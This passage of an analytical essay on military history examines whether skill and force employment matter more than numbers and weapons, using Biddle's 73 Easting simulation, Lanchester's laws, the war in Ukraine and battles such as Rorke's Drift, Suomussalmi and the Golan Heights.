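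The same square-law formula gives an American strength multiplier of between 5 and 7 when the simulated Iraqis made both mistakes and about 1 when they made neither, assuming they had between 86 and 113 vehicles. An analyst who measured the multiplier in the real battle and applied it to a better-prepared enemy would overestimate the American advantage by a factor of at least five.

The simulation suggests that a constant multiplier would not work even if positions and warning were treated as circumstances, under Dupuy's separate factor for posture and surprise, because that factor would have to change with the weapons. When the Iraqis had poor positions, a warning made almost no difference to American losses if the Americans had thermal sights, but raised them from 16 to 39 vehicles if they did not. The sights therefore saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis were surprised and about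 37 when they were not.

Correcting only one mistake helped the Iraqi defenders very little. Digging in properly raised American losses by 3 vehicles, and a warning alone did not raise them at all, but the two together raised them by almost 48. Either mistake was enough to lose the battle. Surprised crews could not use good positions, and in the sandstorm thermal sights let the Americans see exposed tanks from over 1,600 metres further away than the Iraqis could see the Americans.

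Biddle concluded that new technology was widening the gap in real strength between skilled and unskilled armies, but had much less effect on the balance between equally skilled ones. He later developed the point about skill into the set of methods he calls the modern system.

### The critics and Biddle's replies

In 1997 the journal *International Security* published three responses. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, summarises and answers them all.

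Daryl Press argued that either better skill or better technology alone would have kept Coalition losses low. He cited Burqan as evidence that skill was enough, because Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. His evidence for technology was Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the M1 tank had proved almost invulnerable even at short range.

Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were defending or striking troops on the move, which is much easier than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s firing at point-blank range scored between 4 and 11 hits, so the battle is weak evidence of how the M1 would do against competent gunners. Those few hits still destroyed four M1A1s, because the tank's side and rear armour is much thinner than its front.

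Press and Biddle were also partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was so one-sided, and he counted Israel's victory in 1967 as another example. Biddle wanted to explain why the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in that war. Press's view holds up better on his own question, since 1967 shows that a large advantage in skill can produce a rout without the weapons of 1991. His view does not explain why losses in 1991 were so much lower.

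In the exchange, Biddle also suspected that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had had American weapons but used them as badly as they used their own. On this view, how lethal weapons had become mattered more than which side had the better ones. He compared 1991 with March 1918, when German assault troops had better skills than the British and equipment at least as good. The Germans broke through, but their loss rate was at least a hundred times the Coalition's.

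Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle's case rested almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle, 73 Easting, and left out air power. They preferred to explain the outcome by "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening, and by friction, Clausewitz's term for everything that goes wrong in war. Thomas Keaney also stressed air power and said that 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis rarely massed on a defensive front of any size.

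Biddle replies that the simulation fills about eight of his article's 40 pages and that he used it to test a theory he had argued for on other grounds. He adds that the Iraqi force that blocked VII Corps had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometres, and that its other battles ended much as 73 Easting did. He also does not accept that bombing had made the Iraqis incompetent, because they had fought little better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious air threat. Mahnken and Watts illustrated situation awareness with the battles of Burqan and Khafji, but in both the Iraqis surprised the Coalition and still lost heavily.

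These replies deal with most of the objections about air power and how typical the battle was. But the evidence that skill and technology multiply each other's effects, rather than adding to them, still comes mainly from the simulation, and Biddle records its limits in his notes.

Janus gives every crew American standards of skill unless someone programs in a mistake. The simulated Iraqis who lost fewer vehicles than the Americans were therefore American-quality soldiers in Iraqi equipment. Better digging and a radio call would not have given the real Republican Guard that level of skill. The result also depends on the type of position. Biddle gave the Iraqis ramps, so a tank could hide completely and then drive up to fire. When the US Army ran its own version with the turrets always exposed, the results were much closer to those for a defence with one mistake left uncorrected.

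The simulated Americans also followed their historical routes in every case. One American officer told Biddle that his plan of manoeuvre would have been the same under the changed conditions, but commanders can drop a plan once they start losing vehicles, and several did that night. Bourque describes a brigade of the 1st Infantry Division that destroyed nine of its own vehicles in a confused close-range fight, then pulled back and used its artillery instead. A brigade of the 3rd Armored Division advanced only four kilometres in 12 hours against Iraqi troops who held their ground. The figure of almost 50 is therefore better read as an estimate of the regiment's losses if it had kept attacking regardless than as a forecast of its likely losses.

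Bourque also reports a real fight that resembles the simulated one. At about 6 pm on 26 February, just north of the 73 Easting battlefield, a cavalry squadron in Bradleys ran into an Iraqi tank unit that was dug in and ready. Iraqi fire hit 9 of the squadron's 13 Bradleys, or about 70%, the same share that the simulated Americans lost against an error-free defence. The squadron withdrew with two dead and 12 wounded, partly from American fire, and later recovered all its vehicles. Bradleys are a poor match for tanks, so Iraqi readiness is not the only possible reason for the losses. But the squadron belonged to the same army and had the same command of the air as Eagle Troop, which had destroyed dozens of Iraqi vehicles without a casualty less than two hours earlier.

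## Does the way a force fights matter more than its numbers and weapons?

Biddle turned his explanation of the 1991 war into a general theory in *Military Power* (2004). By 1914, he argues, firepower had become so lethal that moving large groups of soldiers across open ground was suicidal. Since then, better weapons have mainly extended the range at which they can kill exposed soldiers. An army therefore has to reduce its exposure before its numbers or weapons can help it much. The armies of the First World War had learned to do this by 1918, and Biddle calls their methods the modern system.

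### How the modern system reduces enemy fire

The modern system combines methods for small units with methods for whole armies.

| Method | Attacker | Defender | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover and concealment | Moves behind hills, woods and buildings | Digs in and camouflages positions | The enemy can't see the target or can't hit it |
| Dispersion | Advances in small, separate groups | Spreads positions out | Each shell hits fewer people |
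| Suppression | Fires at defenders while other troops move | Pins attackers down and fires at their supporting weapons | The enemy shoots less often and less accurately |
| Independent small units | Each squad picks its own route | Each position fights on if cut off | Troops can use small patches of cover |
| Combined arms | Tanks, infantry and artillery advance together | Guns, infantry and tanks defend together | Each arm deals with threats to the others |
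| Depth | Prepares to fight through several lines | Holds positions many kilometres deep | The opening bombardment misses much of the defence |
| Reserves | Keeps troops back to exploit a gap | Keeps troops back to close a gap | Much of the force stays out of range until needed |
| Differential concentration | Masses troops in a few sectors | Shifts troops to the threatened sector | Firepower is greatest where it matters most |

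The methods depend on each other. Cover is never continuous, so attackers need suppressive fire while they cross the gaps. Small groups can slip forward through broken ground, but they need artillery or tanks when they meet a strong position. Depth gives a defender time, which is of little use without reserves to send.

These methods also have drawbacks. Troops who move from cover to cover advance slowly, and officers find it hard to control soldiers they can't see. A defence in depth gives up ground where people may live. A ruler who fears a coup may not want junior officers who are used to acting on their own initiative. Biddle thinks these difficulties are why many armies have never mastered the system, even though its methods are not secret.

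### Why better weapons widen the gap

Suppose attackers advance at 100 metres a minute against rifles that reach 400 metres. Attackers who walk across open ground are under fire for four minutes, while those who stay behind cover until the last 200 metres are under fire for two. If the defenders then get weapons that reach 2,000 metres, the exposed attackers are under fire for 20 minutes, but those who use cover are still under fire for only two.

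If losses are proportional to time under fire, the skilled attackers lost soldiers at half the rate of the unskilled before the new weapon and at a tenth of the rate after it. If the two armies fought each other with equal firepower, the skilled army's attrition-rate advantage would rise from 2 to 10. Under the square law, it could then match an unskilled army 3.2 times its size, up from 1.4 times, even though both sides had received the same weapon. If both armies used cover, the new weapon would not change their relative strength.

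The example is oversimplified, because real weapons and sensors also get better at finding people behind cover. Biddle claims only that the modern system reduces the effect of new technology.

The same reasoning applies to numbers. An army that can't limit its exposure loses its extra soldiers before they can do much, so a large numerical advantage may be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on the enemy. The strength multiplier therefore varies with how both sides fight, as it did in the simulated version of 73 Easting.

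Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can overwhelm better tactics, and he thinks that the Coalition's technology would probably have won the 1991 war anyway. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post about his book, corrects a reviewer who thought Biddle was claiming that force employment always wins.

### Three kinds of test

Biddle chose case studies in which his theory and the usual explanations predicted different results. One was Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918, which came after more than three years in which neither side could break through in the west. Germany had few tanks and only a small numerical advantage across the whole front, so an analyst who looked at numbers and technology would have expected another failure. But German assault troops advanced in small groups behind a short, intense bombardment, and many of the British defenders were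 too far forward, with unfinished positions behind them. The Germans broke through and advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks.

Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, is the reverse case. The British attacked near Caen in Normandy with three armoured divisions, more than 1,000 tanks and well over 1,000 heavy bombers. They lost at least 300 tanks and gained about 11 kilometres without breaking through, although they had more of almost everything than the Germans, including the tanks and aircraft generally thought to have restored movement to war. Their tanks had advanced in dense masses, mostly without infantry, against a defence many kilometres deep with reserves behind it.

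Together these battles are good evidence that numbers and technology don't settle the result, but weaker evidence that force employment does, because other things also differed. In 1918, thick fog hid the German assault troops, and the British army they hit was holding a long front with few divisions. At Goodwood, the tanks had to pass through a small bridgehead, and historians still argue over whether the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, wanted a breakthrough or mainly meant to keep German tanks away from the Americans. Analysts could classify the German concentration in 1918 either as an advantage in numbers, because the Germans greatly outnumbered the British where they attacked, or as force employment, because German commanders chose to mass troops there. Biddle's theory treats it as force employment.

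The third case was Desert Storm, which let Biddle check whether the theory still held with the weapons of 1991.

The statistical analysis covers many more wars and battles but tests the theory less directly. Large databases of battles record troops, casualties and winners, but not whether an army used cover or kept reserves, so Biddle looked for patterns that should appear if his theory was right. For example, results should have varied more as weapons improved, because more lethal weapons would do more damage only to armies that stayed exposed. He judged the patterns consistent with his theory. He also found that the standard measures of national military capability predicted results no better than a coin flip. That is a problem for theories based on material strength, but it doesn't show that Biddle's theory is right.

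The third test was the simulation of 73 Easting, which gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but only for one battle.

### Iraq in 2003

In 2007, Biddle applied the same argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq, which took Baghdad in three weeks with few losses. Many people attributed this success to the speed of the advance, precise weapons and good information about the enemy. Biddle used 176 interviews with participants on both sides to check whether these factors had the effects people claimed.

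Many Iraqi soldiers had deserted or planned to desert before the Coalition advance began, which suggests that its speed did not break their morale. In one battalion of 520 men, 90 deserted before the bombing started, and only 150 remained when the commander surrendered. The Coalition's information and precision also did not stop the Iraqis from moving parts of four Republican Guard divisions into the path of the advance. Some Iraqis fought hard in the cities, but with little skill. American columns killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 irregular fighters in two armoured raids into Baghdad.

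Biddle concluded that Iraqi weaknesses may have been necessary for the Coalition to win with so few losses. The interviews don't justify a firmer conclusion, because the Coalition never fought a skilled Iraqi army that could serve as a comparison. Some of the weakness was also unwillingness to fight rather than poor tactics, and better trenches would not have kept conscripts from going home.

### Can anyone judge force employment before a battle?

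Planners can count an enemy's tanks from satellite photographs, but they have much more trouble predicting whether the crews will hide them properly under fire. According to the Dupuy Institute, people who build combat models often leave out force employment, the way a force fights, or treat it as constant because they think nobody can measure its effects. Biddle himself called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor". In February 2022, many Western officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within days, largely because they overestimated how well its army would use its equipment.

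Biddle breaks "skill" down into particular methods, such as camouflage, depth and reserves. An observer can look for these in peacetime exercises or earlier wars and does not have to guess at an army's spirit, which improves on Dupuy's combat effectiveness value. But a historian who already knows who won may still find good tactics on the winning side, and a peacetime exercise may not show what troops will do under fire. The theory would be better supported if analysts had rated armies before a series of wars and then compared the ratings with the results.

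Statistical studies of who wins wars raise another objection. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared the effects of wealth, democracy and relative military capability in wars between states. All three contributed to victory, but capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor. This conflicts with Biddle's coin-flip finding and fits better with the Dupuy Institute's data on twentieth-century engagements, in which attackers won more often when they had a large advantage in numbers.

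The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* did not compare capability with force employment, so it can't show which matters more. It also analyzed whole wars, and a state with enough replacements can win a war despite losing many battles. It found that whether democracies in general tended to win depended on whether one country, Israel, counted as Western, so small decisions about the data can change results of this kind. Still, numbers clearly predict something, so the coin-flip result is better read as a criticism of crude national statistics than as evidence that army size doesn't matter.

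### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the largest test of Biddle's theory since he published it. Henkin (2022), in *The "Big Three" Revisited*, looked at the first 200 days and found less of a break with earlier wars than many people had claimed. Biddle reached the same conclusion a year later in *Back In the Trenches* (2023). He argued that the results were mostly familiar, even when the tools were new, because both armies had found countermeasures that reduced the net effect of each new weapon. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he accepted that armies would have to keep adapting but thought the case for dramatic change was weak.

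The early campaigns in Ukraine fit this view fairly well. In September 2022, Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres within days. The following summer, its attacks in the south stalled in minefields and against defences many kilometres deep. Between the two campaigns, the depth of the Russian defences had changed far more than the weapons had.

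Drones have become much more important since then. By late 2025, they caused about 80% of casualties, according to ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*. In Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, the analyst Michael Kofman describes a zone extending 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line where drones attack anything that moves. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, calls the change a revolution in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026).

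The most specific challenge to Biddle is Lynch and Molani's *Dispersion Will Not Save You* (2026). In April 2026, Ukraine began using large numbers of cheap attack drones with a range of up to 200 kilometres against Russian supply routes. By late May, burned-out vehicles littered the M14 highway to Crimea, a road that most drones could not previously reach. Lynch and Molani argue that spreading out protects troops from artillery because a shell damages everything near where it lands. A drone steers itself or is steered to one target and usually destroys only that target, however far away the next one is. In Lanchester's terms, artillery fire is unaimed and drone fire is aimed, so dispersion removes much of the danger from artillery but little of the danger from drones.

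Disguise also becomes less effective. Making a command vehicle look like an ordinary truck works when the enemy has few missiles and saves them for valuable targets, but not when the enemy has enough drones to attack the trucks as well. Lynch and Molani think decoys and fortified positions still help, but that armies need new ways to protect troops and supplies far behind the front.

*The Illusion of the Drone Dome* (Rivero, 2026) draws on Biddle to argue against relying on better defences to solve the drone problem. Jammers, lasers and microwave weapons all help, but an enemy can shield its drones against them, and bad weather weakens lasers. Rivero therefore proposes a form of suppression and combined arms that uses new equipment. Commanders would combine the defences they have with deception, artillery and their own drones to blind the enemy in one place for a limited time, and ground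 troops would advance through the gap.

Rivero's plan does not really rebut Lynch and Molani, who agree that armies must change their methods. If Lynch and Molani are right, one part of the modern system has lost much of its value, while the system's general aim of reducing exposure matters more than ever. But if every successful new tactic counts as part of the modern system, no war could prove Biddle's theory wrong.

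### Have tactics or drones driven Russian losses?

A better test is whether losses changed when tactics did. In 2025, Russian forces relied less on massed assaults and more on small groups that slipped between Ukrainian positions. Euromaidan Press gives Russian casualties of 430,000 in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025, and reports that Russia occupied 31 to 34% more territory in 2025 than in 2024. Casualties per square kilometre therefore fell by about a quarter, even though drones were widespread. Biddle would expect this from an army that reduced its exposure.

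Besides changing its tactics, Russia closed much of Ukraine's lead in drones during 2025, according to Kofman, partly by using them better and partly through sheer numbers. Even so, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) credits Russia with new methods and elite drone units but finds that they produced no decisive breakthrough.

The trend then reversed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources who say that Russian casualties per square mile gained doubled in early 2026. Euromaidan Press projects about 360,000 Russian casualties for the year. If both figures are right and the early rate persists, Russia would gain ground less than half as fast as in 2025. The Jamestown Foundation also reports that artificial intelligence had raised the accuracy of Ukrainian drone strikes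 from 30–50% at the start of the war to 80%, which suggests that technology drove the change. But an analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes Ukraine's improvement much more to the way it combined drones with infantry and artillery than to drones alone. We can't tell from the casualty figures which explanation is right, and the figures come largely from one side in the war.

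Drones might also succeed partly because the armies they face are weak. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* points out that neither side controls the air, and that neither has managed large combined-arms attacks since mid-2023, after heavy losses among its best units. Cheap drones do well against small infantry groups crossing minefields. War on the Rocks makes a similar point, citing the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the medieval age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry.

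This is a fair warning against assuming that every future war will look like Ukraine. It is less reassuring about how better-trained armies would do, because none has yet attacked through a drone zone this deep. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026), who lived in Kyiv and watched Ukrainians use drones, expected the US Army to struggle in the same kind of fight.

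## How heavily outnumbered have better forces been when they won or lost?

In a real battle, numbers, weapons, skill and force employment all act at once. The table shows their combined effect in eight battles where the smaller force was better armed, trained or led. The smaller force won seven.

| Battle | Smaller v larger force | Losses, smaller v larger force | Who attacked, and the terrain | Smaller force's main advantage | Result for smaller force |
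|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,700 British v 20,000 Zulus | about 1,360 killed v perhaps 1,000–3,000 killed | Zulus attacked an unfortified camp | Rifles | Lost |
| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | 150 British v 4,000 Zulus | 17 killed v 400 killed | Zulus attacked a barricaded mission station | Rifles and barricades | Won |
| Ulundi, 1879 | 5,000 British v 20,000 Zulus | 10 killed v about 6,000 killed | Zulus attacked a square of troops in the open | Rifles, Gatling guns and artillery | Won |
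| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 British and Egyptians v about 50,000 Sudanese | 482 casualties v about 10,000 | Sudanese attacked a line with both ends on the Nile | Artillery, machine guns and gunboats | Won |
| Suomussalmi, 1939–40 | 17,000 Finns v 48,000 Soviets | 2,700 casualties v 13,000–29,000 | Soviets invaded, then Finns attacked them in snowbound forest | Skis and winter training | Won |
| Singapore, 1942 | 36,000 Japanese v 85,000 British Empire troops | about 5,000 casualties v about 5,000 and 80,000 prisoners | Japanese attacked an island with weak landward defences | Experience, command and air power | Won |
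| Golan Heights, 1973 | 181 Israeli tanks v 950 Syrian tanks | about 140 out of action v perhaps 800 lost | Syrians attacked across a ditch and minefields | Crew training and prepared positions | Held until reserves came |
| Goose Green, 1982 | about 500 British v about 1,000 Argentines | 17 killed v 45–50 killed and about 960 prisoners | British attacked dug-in troops across open ground | Professional infantry | Won |

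(The Golan figures are for the tanks in place when the war began, but the Syrian losses run to 11 October and include tanks that later Israeli reinforcements destroyed.)

### Three battles on one day in Zululand

British forces fought three battles against the Zulu kingdom, in southern Africa, on 22 January 1879. At Nyezane, about 2,800 men beat 6,000 Zulus, though outnumbered about 2 to 1. At Isandlwana, more than 20,000 Zulus destroyed a force of 1,700, which was outnumbered about 12 to 1. Late that afternoon, about 4,000 men from the same Zulu army attacked the supply depot at Rorke's Drift, where 150 men held out for 12 hours and won, despite being outnumbered about 27 to 1.

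The difference in weapons was much the same each time. The British infantry had modern rifles. Most Zulus carried spears and shields, and those with guns had little training with them. Before the war, the British commander, Lord Chelmsford, promised to show the Zulus "how hopelessly inferior they are to us in fighting power". He believed they would never attack riflemen in the open, according to The Past's *Rorke’s Drift*.

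The National Army Museum's *Zulu War* attributes the British defeat at Isandlwana to several mistakes. Chelmsford did not draw his wagons into a defensive circle, and he led part of his force away to look for the Zulus. The main Zulu army then surprised the camp. The troops he had left there fought in a line that was too long and too far from its ammunition. Rifles gave the British a huge advantage at a distance, but much less once the Zulus were close enough to use their spears.

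Survivors from Isandlwana warned the garrison at Rorke's Drift. The National Army Museum's *Defence of Rorke’s Drift* recounts that the officers considered retreating but decided that the Zulus would easily catch a small column carrying hospital patients. The men built barricades from bags of maize and biscuit boxes, and cut firing holes in the walls. At first the Zulus could not reach the defenders with their spears. Men too badly wounded to shoot reloaded rifles and passed out ammunition, and at nightfall the garrison fell back to a smaller barricade in the centre.

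At Rorke's Drift, 11% of the British and 10% of the Zulus died. Lanchester's test counts forces that lose equal fractions as equally strong, which gives the British a strength multiplier of about 25. At Isandlwana, the square-law formula gives them a multiplier of only about 4 if 1,000 Zulus died, and about 6 if 3,000 did. These estimates count only deaths, and almost every defender of Rorke's Drift was wounded in some way, so 25 is probably too high. Still, men from the same regiment fought the same enemy on the same day in both battles, so most of the difference seems to come from the barricades, the warning and the supply of ammunition at Rorke's Drift.

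The British used stronger formations later in the war. At Khambula in March, they fired from trenches and drove off more than 20,000 Zulus. At Ulundi in July, 5,000 men formed a square in the open with Gatling guns (early hand-cranked machine guns) and artillery. They beat 20,000 Zulus, losing only 10 men.

### Suomussalmi: beating two divisions in turn

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. A week later, its 163rd Rifle Division took the village of Suomussalmi, in the forests of central Finland, and the 44th Motorised Rifle Division set out along a single dirt road to join the 163rd. The Soviets sent about 48,000 men into the area over the whole battle, against 17,000 Finns, but the Finns never had to fight them all at once.

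The Finnish commander, Hjalmar Siilasvuo, put two infantry companies with some mortars and guns on a ridge between two lakes, about six miles down the road from the village. This small force stopped the whole 44th Division. The division's 50 or so tanks could not leave the road, and its infantry was not trained to ski and could go only a few hundred yards into the forest, so most of the division could not fire at the Finns in front of it. Finnish ski patrols raided the column so often that the Soviet commander thought he faced a much larger force. He made no major effort to advance while Siilasvuo, with 11,500 men, broke the 163rd Division a few miles away.

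Siilasvuo then turned on the 44th Division, which was stretched along nearly 20 miles of road. His men had ploughed a parallel road across a chain of frozen lakes to move troops and supplies along the Soviet flank. Just after midnight on 2 January, a battalion of about 1,000 men came out of the forest and captured an artillery battalion whose guns all faced the wrong way. They blocked the road with felled trees and mines. Other units cut the column in more places over the next few days, and within a week they had destroyed it.

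Finnish weapons explain little of this. Siilasvuo had eight field guns for the attack, and his men captured 70. The Finns could also lose a direct fight, as they did in most of their attacks on 5 January. Their main advantages were that they could move off the road and were equipped for temperatures as low as −40°C. Finnish soldiers took turns warming up in heated tents, while many Soviet soldiers slept in holes in the snow. Finnish patrols also destroyed or captured all 55 of the division's field kitchens. By Finnish estimates, the cold caused as many Soviet losses as the fighting did.

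Fighting the enemy in parts also reduced the quality the Finns needed. Under the square law, 17,000 men need an eightfold advantage in attrition rate to match 48,000 at once. If the 48,000 come in two equal groups, one after the other, the required advantage falls to fourfold.

### The Golan Heights: holding on until help came

Israel had occupied the Golan Heights, a plateau in south-western Syria, since 1967. On 6 October 1973, Syria attacked there with about 950 tanks and 70,000 men, against Israel's 181 tanks and 7,500 men. The Israeli force was larger than usual because Israel had hurriedly sent a second tank brigade, whose last battalion arrived two hours before the war began.

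The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) describes how the ground helped the defenders. The Syrians first had to cross a ditch five metres wide, with minefields on both sides. They planned about 30 crossings for the opening assault but made only about 11.

In the north, the Israeli 7th Brigade had 105 tanks between two hills four kilometres apart. Its crews could fire from behind earth banks at Syrians who were crossing almost level ground. By the morning of 9 October, the brigade had only 40 working tanks left, some with almost no ammunition. Then 13 other Israeli tanks attacked the Syrians from the side, and the Syrians pulled back.

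The defence in the south nearly collapsed. When the attack began, the 188th Brigade had 76 working tanks scattered across the weakest part of the line, and 24 hours later it had 13. By then, Syria had taken nearly half of the Israeli-held Golan. Small groups of Israeli tanks still did great damage. In one fight, five of them met a Syrian column that, by the CIA's account, lost 30 to 40 tanks before destroying four of the five.

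Three Israeli reserve divisions began to arrive during the first night and the next day. The Syrians had spread out along several roads and had almost no fresh troops left in the south, so they could not exploit their breakthrough. The CIA thought the fighting confirmed "the primacy of quality over quantity". That seems right but incomplete, because the first 181 Israeli tanks only delayed the 950 Syrian tanks until a much larger Israeli force could reach the battle.

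### The least advantage that each win implies

If a battle continues until one side is gone, an outnumbered winner's attrition-rate advantage must be at least the force ratio under Lanchester's linear law, and at least the square of that ratio under his square law.

| Battle | Least advantage, linear law | Least advantage, square law |
|---|---|---|
| Omdurman | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Goose Green | 2.0 | 4 |
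| Singapore | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Suomussalmi | 2.8 | 8 |
| Ulundi | 4 | 16 |
| Golan Heights | 5.2 | 28 |
| Rorke's Drift | 27 | 710 |

These are minimum values for the combined effect of everything that helped the winner, including good positions, surprise, panic and poor enemy command. The winning soldiers' own quality may account for much less.

The Japanese took Singapore even though the usual figures give the British side more than twice as many men on the ground. Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander, later called his victory a bluff that had only just worked, according to RealClearHistory's *Singapore Was Won By More Than a Bluff* (2017). His opponent, Arthur Percival, insisted that the Japanese had won through superior numbers. Forces News quotes a historian who considers Percival a poor general. It also reports that the officer in charge of preparing Singapore's defence had opposed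 building landward defences because they might harm morale.

Most of the British Empire troops were unhurt when they surrendered. Each side lost about 5,000 killed and wounded, so the average Japanese soldier inflicted losses about 2.4 times as fast as the average enemy soldier. Under the square law, that is a strength multiplier of only about 1.5, which would not have been enough to win if the defenders had fought to the end.

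Goose Green, in the Falkland Islands, also ended in a surrender. According to the official despatch in The London Gazette (1982), British paratroopers crossed open ground in daylight against well-dug positions in depth, surrounded the remaining garrison by nightfall and persuaded it to surrender the next morning. The original garrison had about 650 men, and more Argentines arrived during the battle, so the British were outnumbered about 1.3 to 1 at the start and 2 to 1 only by the end. The British were also attacking, so their better quality had to make up for the defenders' trenches as well as their numbers. The result is compatible with the low end of Dupuy's rough guess of 2.5 to 4 for the British multiplier.

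The minimum can also be far below the real advantage. At Omdurman, in Sudan, the square-law formula gives an attrition-rate advantage of about 37 with losses included, nearly ten times the minimum. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* page lists 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim machine guns on the British and Egyptian side, including those on ten river steamers. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, estimates that perhaps 15,000 of the Sudanese had rifles and the rest had only spears and swords.

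The Sudanese also attacked in separate groups. In HistoryNet's account, 17,000 men made the first assault while a larger force moved round to the north. The 25,800 British and Egyptian troops therefore outnumbered their attackers in that assault, though the battle is often remembered as a victory over a much larger army.

Even the "minimum" advantage can be too high if the larger army gives up early. The Zulus left Rorke's Drift after losing about a tenth of their men. If they were always going to stop at that point, and the garrison would have fought to the last man, the British needed an advantage of only 135 under the square law. Under the linear law, they had to kill 400 Zulus before losing all 150 of their own men, which takes an advantage of 2.7. The advantage needed for the same victory could therefore be anything from about 3 to 700, depending on how the two sides fought and when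 the Zulus would have left.

### How far to trust the numbers

The sizes of older armies are often too uncertain for this kind of calculation. Henry V of England beat the French at Agincourt in 1415. *The truth about Agincourt* (2016), from the University of Southampton, reports the historian Anne Curry's estimate that there were about 8,500 English and 12,000 French. People have often said that the French army was five times the size of Henry's, but Curry says the battlefield was too small for such an enormous force.

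Curry's evidence includes pay and tax records. History Revealed's *Agincourt* explains that both governments paid their soldiers and kept accounts, some of which name individual men. One French tax document gives a plan to raise 6,000 men-at-arms (heavily armoured soldiers) and 3,000 archers. Such records are usually better evidence than a chronicler's guess, but they show whom a government planned to hire or actually paid, not necessarily who was at the battle.

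Other historians still think the English were heavily outnumbered. Clifford Rogers considers the chronicles broadly accurate. In a newspaper report reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he counts about 6,000 English against 10,000 French men-at-arms and 4,000 other troops. Each man-at-arms also had an attendant who could fight, which would bring the French total to 24,000.

| Estimate for Agincourt | French per English soldier | Least English advantage, square law |
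|---|---|---|
| Traditional claim | 5 | 25 |
| Rogers, with attendants | 4 | 16 |
| Rogers, without attendants | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Curry | 1.4 | 2 |

Under the square law, a disagreement about headcounts becomes a much larger disagreement about quality. Curry's figures and the traditional claim differ by a factor of 3.5 in the ratio of numbers, and by a factor of more than 12 in the implied quality advantage. Part of the dispute is about whom to count, which better records would not settle. The same question arises for Singapore, where many of the 85,000 defenders were support troops.

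Modern figures can be unreliable too, especially for enemy losses. The Israelis estimated that Syria lost 650 tanks in front of the 7th Brigade on the Golan. The CIA reports a count of at least 166 wrecks there, made after the Israelis had begun to clear the area, so the true figure is probably in between. The brigade had about 75 tanks put out of action, so its loss-exchange ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 9. At Goose Green, early reports of 250 Argentine dead were about five times too high. The prisoner count there is also uncertain. ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces, gives the official history's figure of 961 but notes that the history's author doubted whether the counting was that precise.

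Nobody knows how many Zulus died at Isandlwana. The Heritage Portal's *British Ammunition Expenditure / Kill Ratio at the Battles of Isandlwana* explains that the first figure, 1,000, came from how many the British thought they should have been able to kill, so any estimate of British quality based on it partly reflects the British opinion of themselves.

### Why famous upsets are a poor sample

People remember victories against long odds because they are rare. If a smaller force wins 5 of every 100 battles when outnumbered five to one, and most books describe those five, a reader would conclude that good troops can often win at those odds. The five winners would also tend to have the strongest positions, the least capable opponents and the best luck, so their average advantage would be a poor guide to the next battle.

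The eight battles in this section have the same bias. Smaller forces won seven of them, whereas in the Dupuy Institute's set of twentieth-century engagements, attackers who outnumbered the defenders at least three to one usually won. Even that set leaves out the many cases in which the smaller force retreated or surrendered before a battle.

Governments and artists add to the bias. According to the National Army Museum, the British government gave out medals for Rorke's Drift hoping to distract the public from Isandlwana. Popular paintings and the 1964 film *Zulu* also depicted the defence. Few people have heard of Nizhnyaya Gora, a village in northern Russia where 47 American soldiers were holding an outpost in January 1919. A Soviet force of more than 1,300 men attacked the area, and the Americans at the exposed end of the village soon had to run.

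### The odds that better forces have beaten

Organised armies with broadly similar weapons have repeatedly beaten enemies two to three times their size. Suomussalmi, Singapore and Goose Green fall roughly in that range, as do the two victories by Frederick the Great that Clausewitz counted. At Vuosalmi in 1944, 30,000 Finns stopped 75,000 to 80,000 Soviet troops. These odds roughly fit most of Dupuy's multipliers, once we allow for position and enemy mistakes.

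Better forces outnumbered four to one or more usually needed another advantage to win. At Ulundi they had far better weapons, and at Rorke's Drift and Khambula they had a similar advantage in weapons combined with barricades or trenches. On the Golan, the defenders had a strong position and did not have to hold it alone for long. Tolvajärvi is one exception. In December 1939, about 4,000 Finns beat 20,000 Soviets there without better weapons or a fortress, but nearly half of the Finns became casualties, so a slightly better-handled Soviet force might have won.

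A fortified position helps troops only while they stay in it. In spring 1919, at Bolshie Ozerki in northern Russia, fewer than 2,000 Allied soldiers in log blockhouses held off about 7,000 Soviet troops for three days. During the same battle, other Allied troops attacked the Soviet-held village and failed to take it.

Advantages in weapons and skill have failed in two main ways. Sometimes the better force lost the conditions that made it better, as the British did at Isandlwana when the Zulus got close to a thin line of riflemen. In other cases, the larger side had enough forces left to keep fighting after its first defeats, as the Soviets did at Kursk and in the Winter War against Finland. In February 1940 the Soviet army concentrated its troops and artillery on the narrow southern front near Leningrad, where the Finns had less room to cut columns apart, and broke through. Finland gave up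 about a tenth of its territory in March, two months after winning at Suomussalmi.

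## Do autonomous weapons favour quality or numbers?

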